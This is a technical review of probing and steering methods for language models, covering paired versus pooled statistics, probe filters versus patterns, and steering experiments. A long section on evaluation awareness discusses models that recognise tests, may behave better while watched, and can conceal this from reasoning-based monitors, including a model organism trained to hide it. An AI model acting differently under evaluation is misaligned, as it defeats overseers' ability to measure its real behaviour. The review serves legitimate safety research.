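With ρ at 0.9, the paired effect is 2.2 times the unpaired one. With ρ at 0.99, it is 7.1 times as large.

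Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports all three quantities. Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and Nadaf asked whether the first training step already pushes the model that way. For each test prompt, Nadaf calculated how strongly a step on insecure code would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, then did the same for a step on the same code presented as teaching material.

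These readings are dot products between gradients and training steps, so they measure gradients, not activations. The statistics are the same, however, because each prompt has two readings that differ only in how the training data framed the code. Across 75 clusters of prompts, the readings had a correlation of 0.9876 and an unpaired effect size of 0.0803. The formula predicts a paired effect size of

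0.0803 / √(2 × 0.0124) = 0.510,

and Nadaf reports 0.502. The formula assumes equal spread in the two conditions, and a difference of about 3% between their standard deviations would account for the gap. Rounding the correlation to 0.99 would change the prediction to 0.57, so correlations this close to 1 need more than two decimal places.

The reading was higher for insecure code in 69% of clusters, as expected for normally distributed shifts with an effect size of 0.5. For the same data without the pairing, Nadaf reports a Cliff's delta of 0.075. Cliff's delta is twice the AUROC minus one, so the AUROC was about 0.54. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the difference would take a little over 30 pairs, compared with about 2,400 prompts in each of two independent samples.

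A threshold on single readings would also fail because ordinary harmless conversations had a higher average reading than insecure code (0.0235 versus 0.0194, on a scale from −1 to 1). Nadaf therefore interprets only the difference between conditions that share the same content.

### Agreement and separation across behaviours

Braun measured a version of each kind of evidence on 36 datasets and compared both with how well steering worked. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and each of its pairs contains the same question with two different answers. Braun recorded the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat at the answer token in layer 13.

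Braun measured agreement as the average cosine between 250 difference vectors and their mean, and separation as the discriminability index d′. This index is the same as the unpaired effect size, which is the distance between the class averages along the mean difference, divided by the standard deviation within the classes. Braun then added the mean difference to the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions, and measured the change in the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

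Steering moved this ratio the wrong way for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Agreement and d′ were correlated with each other, and steering was more reliable where either was higher. The rank correlations were statistically significant for both the average effect and the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

The lengths of the vectors roughly show how much agreement varied. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable ones more than four times as long. If the differences in a dataset have similar lengths, the average cosine is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even the lower figure is compatible with a common shift.

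Braun also fitted a Fisher discriminant and a logistic regression to look for directions that separated the classes better. For the less steerable datasets, the classes overlapped along the mean difference but hardly at all along the fitted directions. Only held-out pairs could show whether the mean difference had missed real separation, because Braun fitted and scored these directions on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries. Separation along the Fisher discriminant was not significantly correlated with separation along the mean difference, so neither measure can replace the other.

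In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to 38 datasets and six models from three families. They used the same measure of agreement, and measured separation as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance of the two classes, summed over all dimensions. They measured steerability as the increase in the model's preference for the target answer per unit of steering strength. The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

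| | Separation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.81 |

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either separation or agreement, though Bhattarai and Alhanai call their separation measure the best predictor. Separation had the higher Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but agreement had the higher rank correlation in all six. After Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, the Pearson correlations were 0.74 for separation and 0.65 for agreement, and both rank correlations were 0.56.

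This is unsurprising, because the two measures have almost the same ingredients. Let R be their separation measure, and let ρ now be the share of the total variance, across all dimensions, that partners have in common. The average squared length of the difference vectors is ‖d̄‖² plus (1 − ρ) times the total variance of the two classes. If the difference vectors have roughly equal lengths, it follows that

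agreement² = R / (R + 1 − ρ).

Agreement and separation must rise and fall together when ρ is similar across datasets, but they can diverge widely when ρ varies. For example, with R at 0.1, agreement is 0.41 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.95 if ρ is 0.99. All the datasets in both studies use short questions with fixed answers, so ρ may not vary much between them. Testing which measure predicts steering better would require datasets with similar separation and very different content offsets.

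The length of the mean difference is a poor substitute for either measure. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between this length and how strongly the steered outputs expressed the behaviour. However, the paper did not divide the length by the spread of the activations. It also used the level of the behaviour after steering as its outcome, which can be high because the model would have shown the behaviour anyway.

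### Choosing among answers and judging a single answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a direct comparison between ranking the answers to one question and judging answers pooled from many questions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four options. For each of 50 training questions, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong answers from the activation of the correct one, and averaged these differences to get a direction. They scored each answer to a new question along this direction.

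For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.693 across 1,999 answers to 500 questions, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave each answer. Armstrong and colleagues also state that the correct answer ranked first on 69.3% of questions, against 33.3% by chance. But chance is 25% with four options, and the study's main results give 61.1% for the same model and method. The matching digits suggest that the AUROC was mistakenly restated as a share of questions, so 61.1% is the safer figure.

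The reported AUROC is consistent with the class averages of 0.0255 and −0.0084 and the standard deviation of about 0.048, which imply an AUROC of 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed. If the four scores for each question were also independent, the correct answer would rank first on only about 46% of questions. It ranks first on 61.1%, which implies a correlation of about 0.65 between the scores of answers to the same question. With that correlation, a correct answer would outscore a given wrong answer to its own question about 80% of the time, compared with 69% for a wrong answer to another question. These estimates also assume that the AUROC and the ranking result come from the same direction and comparable questions, but they suggest that content offsets account for much of the variation in the scores.

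Armstrong and colleagues compared the direction with a logistic regression trained on the same 50 questions. The two chose answers about equally well, differing by at most 2.1 percentage points across models and tasks. The comparison measured ranking within each question, so a different linear rule could still separate the pooled answers better. Fifty questions with four answers each are also too few to find the best rule in a space of 1,536 dimensions.

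The study also shows that consistency alone can be misleading. Armstrong and colleagues computed a second direction by subtracting the activation for a question alone from the activation for the question with its correct answer. In the three smallest models, these differences were three to five times as consistent, relative to their spread, as the differences between correct and wrong answers. Yet choosing answers with the second direction gave the correct one on only 26% to 35% of questions, compared with 45% to 67% for the first. Adding any answer, right or wrong, shifts the activation in much the same way, so the consistent shift in the second set of pairs mostly reflected the presence of an answer.

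Studies of hallucination detection often work with answers that a model has generated, and these don't form complete pairs. In this setting, a pooled AUROC can be much higher than accuracy within questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model answers them correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it answers them correctly 10% of the time. A detector that gives every answer to an easy question a score of 1 and every answer to a hard question a score of 0 has a pooled AUROC of

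0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

The first term covers comparisons between correct answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones, and the second counts ties as half. All answers to the same question tie, so the AUROC within any one question is 0.5. The detector has learned only which questions are hard, not which answers are wrong. Its pooled AUROC would also be 0.5 if the data contained exactly one correct and one wrong answer to each question.

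*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* reports AUROC both within questions and pooled across them. Several of its baseline methods give every answer to a question the same score, so their within-question AUROC is exactly 50% regardless of their pooled AUROC. Of the three methods that score answers individually, HARP had a noticeably larger drop from pooled to within-question AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More of HARP's pooled performance there evidently came from differences between questions. On TyDiQA-GP, the two results were much closer for all three methods.

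Knowing which questions are hard is still useful for deciding when to distrust a model. But it doesn't help choose the best of several answers to the same question, and it doesn't show that the model's activations distinguish a true answer from a false one.

### From two candidates to thousands

Image search is an intermediate case between comparing the two members of a matched pair and applying one threshold to everything. A search ranks many candidates for one query, so anything that depends only on the query cancels, but differences between the candidates remain. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) compared how well six models that link images and text did at search and on matched pairs.

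Beňová and colleagues' first benchmark, SVO-Probes, tests whether a model scores the image that matches a caption higher than an image with a different subject, verb or object. They describe accuracy on these pairs as close to 100%, but their results range from 82% to 91%. When the models searched the full dataset, only 6% to 17% of queries returned a top result that the benchmark listed as correct.

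Most of this gap comes from incomplete labels. The benchmark lists few correct matches for each query, though many other images or captions also fit. On a sample of 100 captions and 100 images, human judges accepted the top result for 54% to 90% of queries, but only 6% to 21% were correct under the benchmark's labels. The models were much better at search than their benchmark scores suggested, though their top result was still sometimes wrong.

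Search gets harder as the number of candidates grows, even when each comparison is easy. A model that scores the right image above a random one 99% of the time would still rank, on average, about 130 of the 13,285 images above the right one. Difficulty also depends on which wrong candidates are included. On SVO-Probes, the correct item outscored the benchmark's prepared alternatives 85% to 96% of the time, but only 77% to 88% of the time against wrong items that other models had retrieved. Ten of these items reduced success about as much as 200 to 430 random ones.

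The order was the opposite on a second benchmark, SugarCrepe, where the prepared captions were harder to reject than the wrong captions that other models had retrieved. Closely matched pairs can therefore be easier or harder than the comparisons a model makes in use, so researchers have to measure the difference for each dataset.

On SVO-Probes, Beňová and colleagues also checked whether models that succeeded on a query's matched pairs were more likely to succeed at search for the same query. The top search result was correct for 52% to 91% of the queries where the model had preferred the right item to every prepared alternative, and for 53% to 86% of the rest, depending on the model and the direction of search. They found no significant association for any model, but each model failed the matched comparison on only 14 to 35 queries, so the test could have missed a moderate association.

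## An example: directions for whether a model is being tested

Developers test models to learn how they will behave in use, and a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They usually measure it by having a second model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking is also unreliable, because the question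 itself suggests a test. A model's activations might reveal that it recognises a test without anyone asking.

### The first probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a direction from matched pairs and tested how well it separated a population of prompts. Their pairs came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". The direction was the mean difference in activations at the answer. They used it to score 400 prompts from a benchmark called the Situational Awareness Dataset, averaging over each prompt's tokens. Half the prompts were labelled as testing and half as deployment. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length.

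Both members of each pair contain the same question, so they differ in what they claim about the model's situation, not in the situation itself. The direction could still be useful if a model represents the claim and the situation in the same way. The 400 prompts were meant to test whether it does.

Later studies used the same method to compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied it to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that scores rise predictably with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such trend across 11 models. The best AUROC in the Gemma 2 family fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, while in Qwen 2.5 it rose, fell and then partly recovered.

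### The same tasks in 36 combinations of framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked how much these results depend on the words that announce a test. Noël wrote six evaluation framings, including a trial watched by human supervisors, and six deployment framings, including a private chat, a request from a live app and one step in a longer job for a user. All twelve introduced the same task texts, so the members of a matched pair differed only in their framing. Noël computed a mean difference for each of the 36 combinations of an evaluation framing with a deployment framing, in ten models.

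Within one combination, the difference vectors point in almost the same direction. The difference from a single task has a cosine of 0.9925 with the average over all tasks, and averages from two separate halves of the tasks have a cosine of 0.9995 with each other. Directions from different combinations have an average cosine of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

A simple model accounts for both results. Write the direction for evaluation framing j and deployment framing k as

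c + eⱼ − fₖ,

where c is common to all combinations, eⱼ comes from the particular evaluation framing and fₖ from the particular deployment framing. The task text cancels. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to the common part, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If the parts are roughly perpendicular, two directions should have a cosine of about 0.27 when they share neither framing, 0.67 when they share the evaluation framing and 0.59 when they share the deployment framing. Each direction has 35 others to compare with. Five share its evaluation framing, five share its deployment framing and 25 share neither, so the average should be

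(5 × 0.67 + 5 × 0.59 + 25 × 0.27) / 35 = 0.37,

which matches the measured figure. Two researchers who each wrote both framings from scratch should therefore expect a cosine nearer 0.27 than 0.37.

These figures support the earlier objection to using the same two instructions in every pair. Adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of c + eⱼ − fₖ but can't show how much of it is c. The cosine of 0.99 is therefore evidence that the two framings have a repeatable effect, not that the model represents being tested.

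The common part is still substantial, since unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero. It may reflect the idea of being tested, but some of it may come from negation, because all three deployment framings that Noël prints in full also include a statement that no one is grading or reviewing the exchange.

The near-perfect agreement between tasks also depends on keeping the wording fixed. In the question pairs that Manek released, where each question is worded differently, a single pair's difference had a cosine of only 0.138 with the average difference. Averages from separate halves of the questions still had a cosine of 0.931 with each other, so the average was stable.

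### A size trend that changes sign

Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across layers, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen2.5 when the supervised-trial framing is contrasted with three deployment framings. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

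| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step in a longer job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from a live app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they happened to choose the top row, and that it shrinks if they chose the bottom row. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for the other 15.

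With four models, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance, so Noël recalculated the 36 slopes on separate halves of the scoring prompts. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The choice of prompts therefore explains little of each combination's trend, though the choice of models could still explain it. In six Qwen3 models and four OLMo 2 models, the correlations were again a mix of positive and negative, with 67% and 83% positive, respectively. There may be a weak upward trend besides the effect of the framing, but a study with one combination could easily miss it or find the opposite.

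Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. A much larger share arose because the models' ranking changed with the framing, which more scoring prompts can't fix. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine combinations, even if the models really differ as much as the published scores imply. These estimates are rough because they come from only four models. In OLMo 2, differences between models accounted for 13.1% of the variance.

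Details that papers rarely report also affected the scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description. When the analysis included the choice of version, that choice accounted for 27.5% of the variance. During the project, a change in a file's line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues held up after the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models have more layers, so their best layer is more likely to score well by luck. When Noël subtracted the expected contribution of luck, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Luck in choosing a layer therefore doesn't explain the trend, but a different set of questions might still change it. Testing that would require running all 15 models again.

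Noël also re-examined Manek's claim that the best layer moves from late in the network to early as models grow. This claim held up less well. When Noël resampled the data, the best layer for a single model typically varied across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%. The best layer may well shift with model size, but the method can't locate it precisely enough to show this.

### A scoring set that words alone can separate

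The 400 scoring prompts are a population, and the two groups in it differ in more than their labels, as in the earlier example of true statements about cities and false ones about animals. The prompts labelled as testing are multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier that only counts words, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted testing, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment.

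This classifier's success shows that any direction related to prompt format can score well without representing evaluation. It doesn't prove that the directions depend on wording, because the classifier learned from the labels of the scoring set, whereas the directions came from other data. Nguyen and colleagues had ruled out prompt length and the number of special characters as explanations, but both are much weaker cues than the words themselves.

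Noël also scored directions whose labels carry no information, made by applying random sign flips to the question pairs that Manek released, and took the best layer as before. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, these directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score of 0.190 was below their average score in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

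Shuffled directions can score this well because the two groups of prompts differ in so many ways that most directions separate them a little, with one group or the other scoring higher. Ignoring which group scores higher and choosing the best layer then turns a small separation into a fairly high score. The random directions in Nguyen and colleagues' study were a weaker test because they were applied at only one layer. Averaging their AUROCs would also hide any separation, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3.

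The shuffled directions may still carry some information, however. Luo and colleagues found that flipping signs can preserve much of the original direction, although this is less likely here because the individual pair differences align so weakly with their mean. Flipping signs also undoes the balance between the answer letters A and B, so the resulting directions might respond to multiple-choice prompts. Shuffled directions could then score well by detecting format, which would still undermine the published scores as evidence of evaluation awareness.

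### Separating context from format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, started from the population design and tried to remove format as an explanation. The study crosses the purpose of a prompt with its format, which gives four groups:

- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** questions from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Evaluation, casual format:** the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
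- **Deployment, casual format:** the first messages of real conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot logs.
- **Deployment, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured problems.

Earlier probes typically learned to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user messages. Devbunova trained a logistic regression on that contrast, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B and casual messages matched in length to the questions. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that each probe classified as "evaluation".

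| Training data | Evaluation, benchmark | Evaluation, casual | Deployment, casual | Deployment, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual user messages | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed format almost perfectly. It classified 94.5% of the user messages rewritten in benchmark format as "evaluation", and none of the casual evaluation prompts. Rewriting user messages in a formal tone without the benchmark structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

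This shows that the probe misclassified the purpose of the prompts, but it might still have correctly detected how the model represents them. Devbunova's labels record only where each prompt came from. If Llama represents any prompt with four lettered options as a test, then a probe that labels a rewritten user message "evaluation" is reading the model correctly.

Other models do seem to judge by format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models to classify Devbunova's prompts directly. Gemma 2 9B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, because it took most benchmark-format user messages for tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, examined the reasons models gave for such judgements. In models with fewer than 5 billion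 parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, about 60% did, and roughly 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model remembered. However, a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Why "paired training" has no pairs

Devbunova's "paired training" pools all four groups and fits one classifier with one threshold. It doesn't subtract one member of a pair from the other. If the groups are equal in size, a rule that looks only at format will be right for half the prompts, so the classifier has to use something else to do better.

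Each rewritten message in the data forms a natural pair with its original. But both are labeled "deployment" and differ only in format, so subtracting one from the other would give a direction for benchmark format. No two prompts in the study have the same content and format but a different purpose.

The balanced probe could therefore have learned to detect the source of each prompt. Every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and every evaluation prompt came from somewhere else, so a probe that recognised typical ShareGPT content would classify all four groups correctly. Testing on the held-out prompts can't rule this out, because they came from the same sources as the training prompts.

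The casual evaluation prompts make this explanation more likely. In a MuTual item, the question that tests reasoning comes after the dialogue, but Devbunova kept only the dialogue's first turn. An opening line would give a model little evidence that it is being tested, yet the balanced probe labelled 100% of these lines "evaluation". The probe could have done this just by recognising MuTual's style. The rewritten messages may also have a recognisable style, because a single model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them all.

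Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as "evaluation". This might be correct if Llama represents such prompts as ordinary requests, but probes that had learned to detect particular sources or layouts would give the same result. A better test would hold out whole sources, training the probes on some benchmarks and chat logs and testing them on others.

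### Whether models represent being tested

Noël's and Devbunova's studies show that two common kinds of evidence for a representation of being tested are weak. A direction from a single combination of framings mostly reflects the wording of those framings, and a probe trained on benchmarks and chats mostly reflects format. Neither study claims that models lack such a representation.

The two studies also concern different abilities. Noël's framings tell the model that it is in a trial, so the part these framings share could at most show that models represent being told about a test. Devbunova's prompts don't state their purpose, so a model would have to infer it, which is closer to what worries evaluators. The balanced probe would be evidence of that inference if its labels didn't coincide with source.

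Nayan and colleagues connected the two designs by scoring Devbunova's prompts along directions built from question pairs. Directions built this way can't have been fitted to the prompts' sources through the labels. Across ten Gemma models, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer, but the average over all layers ranged from only 0.46 to 0.60. The best-layer figures are weak evidence without a comparison to shuffled directions, because Noël's shuffled directions reached similar values on other prompts.

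Nayan and colleagues also argue that models have a representation of evaluation that doesn't depend on format. A probe trained on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts. However, several of the rewrites only add the same passage to every prompt, so the words that distinguish the two groups remain.

A label based on whether the model recognises a test would avoid many of these problems. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol's frequency to below 1% on every dataset where they tried this, so the symbol depends on more than question format.

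They then tested whether directions computed from the original model could predict the symbol before it appeared. Four of the directions came from contrasting prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Just before the model began to reason, these four had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 over four sets of prompts. One reached 0.931 on one set, but the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol even better on that set. The best probe, which used examples of the original model's reasoning about tests, had a median of 0.661.

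*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found a similar gap with prompts of the same kind. Its directions separated benchmark questions from user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at each of the six models' best layer, though the AUROC fell below chance at some other layers. The directions were mostly no better than random ones at predicting which answers would mention a test, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention one, so there were few mentions to predict.

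Donnelly and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against these directions because the symbol appeared often enough to test them properly. However, the symbol was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item, and slightly less common where it had suspected that someone was checking its intentions. The symbol mainly marks that the model recognized an exam-like question, so the experiment provides less evidence about whether a probe could detect a model that suspects a safety test.

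## What each kind of evidence supports about steering

A developer with a direction for evaluation awareness could subtract it from the model's activations during a test and hope that the model then behaves as it would in ordinary use. Matched differences and population separability both describe unaltered activations, so neither can show whether the subtraction would cause that behavior, but they support different parts of the case for steering.

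### From a matched difference to a steering claim

Three premises lead from a matched difference to the claim that adding a vector v will produce a behaviour:

1. Adding the concept to an input shifts the model's activations by roughly v.
2. Adding v to the activations of other inputs affects later layers in the same way as adding the concept to those inputs.
3. Later layers use this effect to produce the behaviour.

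Matched pairs are direct evidence for the shift, provided that it reflects the concept rather than its wording and recurs on new content.

The score's poor AUROC is no objection to steering, because none of the premises requires the two populations to be separable. A monitor compares each activation with a fixed threshold, whereas steering moves each activation from its current position. In the ten invented questions, adding one point to a false answer's score always gives the score of the true answer to the same question, so 22 becomes 23 and 77 becomes 78. The content offset stays the same, and its value doesn't need to be known.

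The same holds for whole activations. Let F(a) be the behaviour that later layers produce from activation a, measured for example as the log-odds of one answer over another. For a small push,

F(a + v) − F(a) ≈ g · v,

where g is the gradient, which records how much F changes with each entry of the activation. Separability depends on the within-class covariance Σ, which doesn't appear in this formula. In the earlier two-entry example, making the second entry vary more with the content ruined the separation but left every difference vector unchanged, so for any given g the predicted effect of steering stays the same.

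Content can still affect steering through g, which may vary between inputs. Later layers usually rescale activations to a standard length before using them, so a fixed push counts for about half as much in an activation that is twice as long. The same push can also help on some questions and backfire on others, and Braun found that it backfired on about a third of questions. The overlap between two populations doesn't measure these differences in how later layers respond.

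### Why the argument needs an intervention

More matched pairs can't establish that adding v works like changing the input. A changed word alters the activations at its own position and at later tokens, in every layer. Steering often alters a single layer, and later layers can still use earlier tokens that describe the original input. The vector is also an average, so it loses most of what varies from pair to pair. Adding it will do little if later layers rely on that variation.

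The shift may also have no effect on later layers, or affect something other than what was intended. Miglani and colleagues computed a direction from passing and failing programs. It ranked attempts at the same problem fairly well, but adding it lowered the pass rate. Only changing the activations and observing the output could have revealed this.

A different choice of direction may not help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to make a model answer more questions correctly, including adding a probe's weight vector, adding the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers, and training small add-on modules to push the activations. None consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions. One module, trained by reinforcement learning, raised its reward during training but did no better than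 a random direction of equal size on 12 held-out tasks. The tests were small enough to miss a modest effect, but they provide no evidence that adding the mean difference or the probe's weight vector improves the model's answers.

### Filters and patterns

Even when a concept affects behaviour, the best direction for reading it can differ from the direction in which it moves the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A probe's weights form a filter, which extracts a signal from measurements. The signal's pattern is the way the measurements change when the signal changes. A filter's weights can mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before removing tissue, even when the filter reads the signal perfectly.

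Suppose an activation's first entry is y + n and its second is n, where y is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and n depends on the content. The filter (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers y exactly. But the concept changes only the first entry, so its pattern is (1, 0). The filter includes the second entry only to cancel n. Steering along the filter would therefore lower the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect.

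Multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the activations gives its pattern. For two equally common classes, that covariance is Σ + ¼ ΔμΔμᵀ, where Δμ is the mean difference. Applying it to the Fisher discriminant gives

(Σ + ¼ ΔμΔμᵀ) Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + D²/4) Δμ,

where D is the distance between the classes along the discriminant, in standard deviations. The pattern of the best linear filter is therefore the mean difference, up to scale.

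Real probes behave in much the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the patterns of 150 probes had a median cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference in both models. The weight vectors had a median cosine with the patterns of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights also depended more on the training questions than the patterns and mean differences did. Each probe had five versions trained on different subsets, and the weight vectors of the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for patterns and mean differences. The distance of the weights from both the pattern and the mean difference is more informative than the match between those two, which the algebra nearly guarantees.

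This doesn't prove that the pattern steers better, because that depends on what later layers read. In the two-entry example, the mean difference is (1, 0.3) and the Fisher discriminant is (0.01, 30). If later layers read the activation along the discriminant, a push along the discriminant changes their reading about 3.5 times as much as a push of the same length along the mean difference. If they read only the first entry, the push along the mean difference changes it almost 3,000 times as much. The case for the mean difference is that it reproduces the average change caused by the input, whichever entries later layers read. Which direction steers a real model better has to be tested by experiment.

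### Steering from the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested many directions between the two. They computed

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

and scaled the result to length one. A small λ gives a direction that corrects strongly for variation within the classes, and a large λ gives nearly the mean difference. They used 13 values of λ, from a thousandth to a thousand times the average variance per dimension, which they call τ, and added the mean difference itself as an endpoint. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each steered at one layer a little before the middle.

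For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false answer. For sentiment, they cut off each review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones.

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so comparing directions at arbitrary strengths would be misleading. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the strength for each direction so that all of them had the same small side effect. They measured this side effect by steering the models on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and calculating how much the next-word probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

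The best probes had λ near τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times τ. Sadeghi and Becker treated directions within one standard error of the best as tied. The tied steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the tied probes were in all six combinations of model and concept. When they varied the layer, the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations by a slightly looser criterion.

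The texts are not strict minimal pairs. The truthfulness data contain 5,882 true and false answers to 817 questions, usually with several of each per question, and the reviews are not paired. The study is therefore good evidence about the mean difference as a steering direction, but it doesn't test whether higher within-pair consistency leads to better steering.

The probes also read different texts from those Sadeghi and Becker used for steering. The sentiment probe, for example, read up to 120 words of each review. In a second experiment, they used the same texts for probing and steering. They call these matched texts, but the texts are still not matched pairs. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the intermediate direction, they chose the one that steered best on half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half.

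| Concept and model | λ = τ, different texts | λ = τ, same texts | Intermediate, different texts | Intermediate, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
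| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With different texts, a direction partway between the mean difference and the probe steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With the same texts, this gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen, so it depended largely on the mismatch between texts.

Truthfulness in Gemma is an exception to the idea that probes steer badly. With the same texts, the direction at λ = τ, which is among the best probes, steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, but the mean difference was a poor choice for steering. The study supports the claim that the best probe and the best steering direction differ,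 but not that the mean difference always steers better than a probe.

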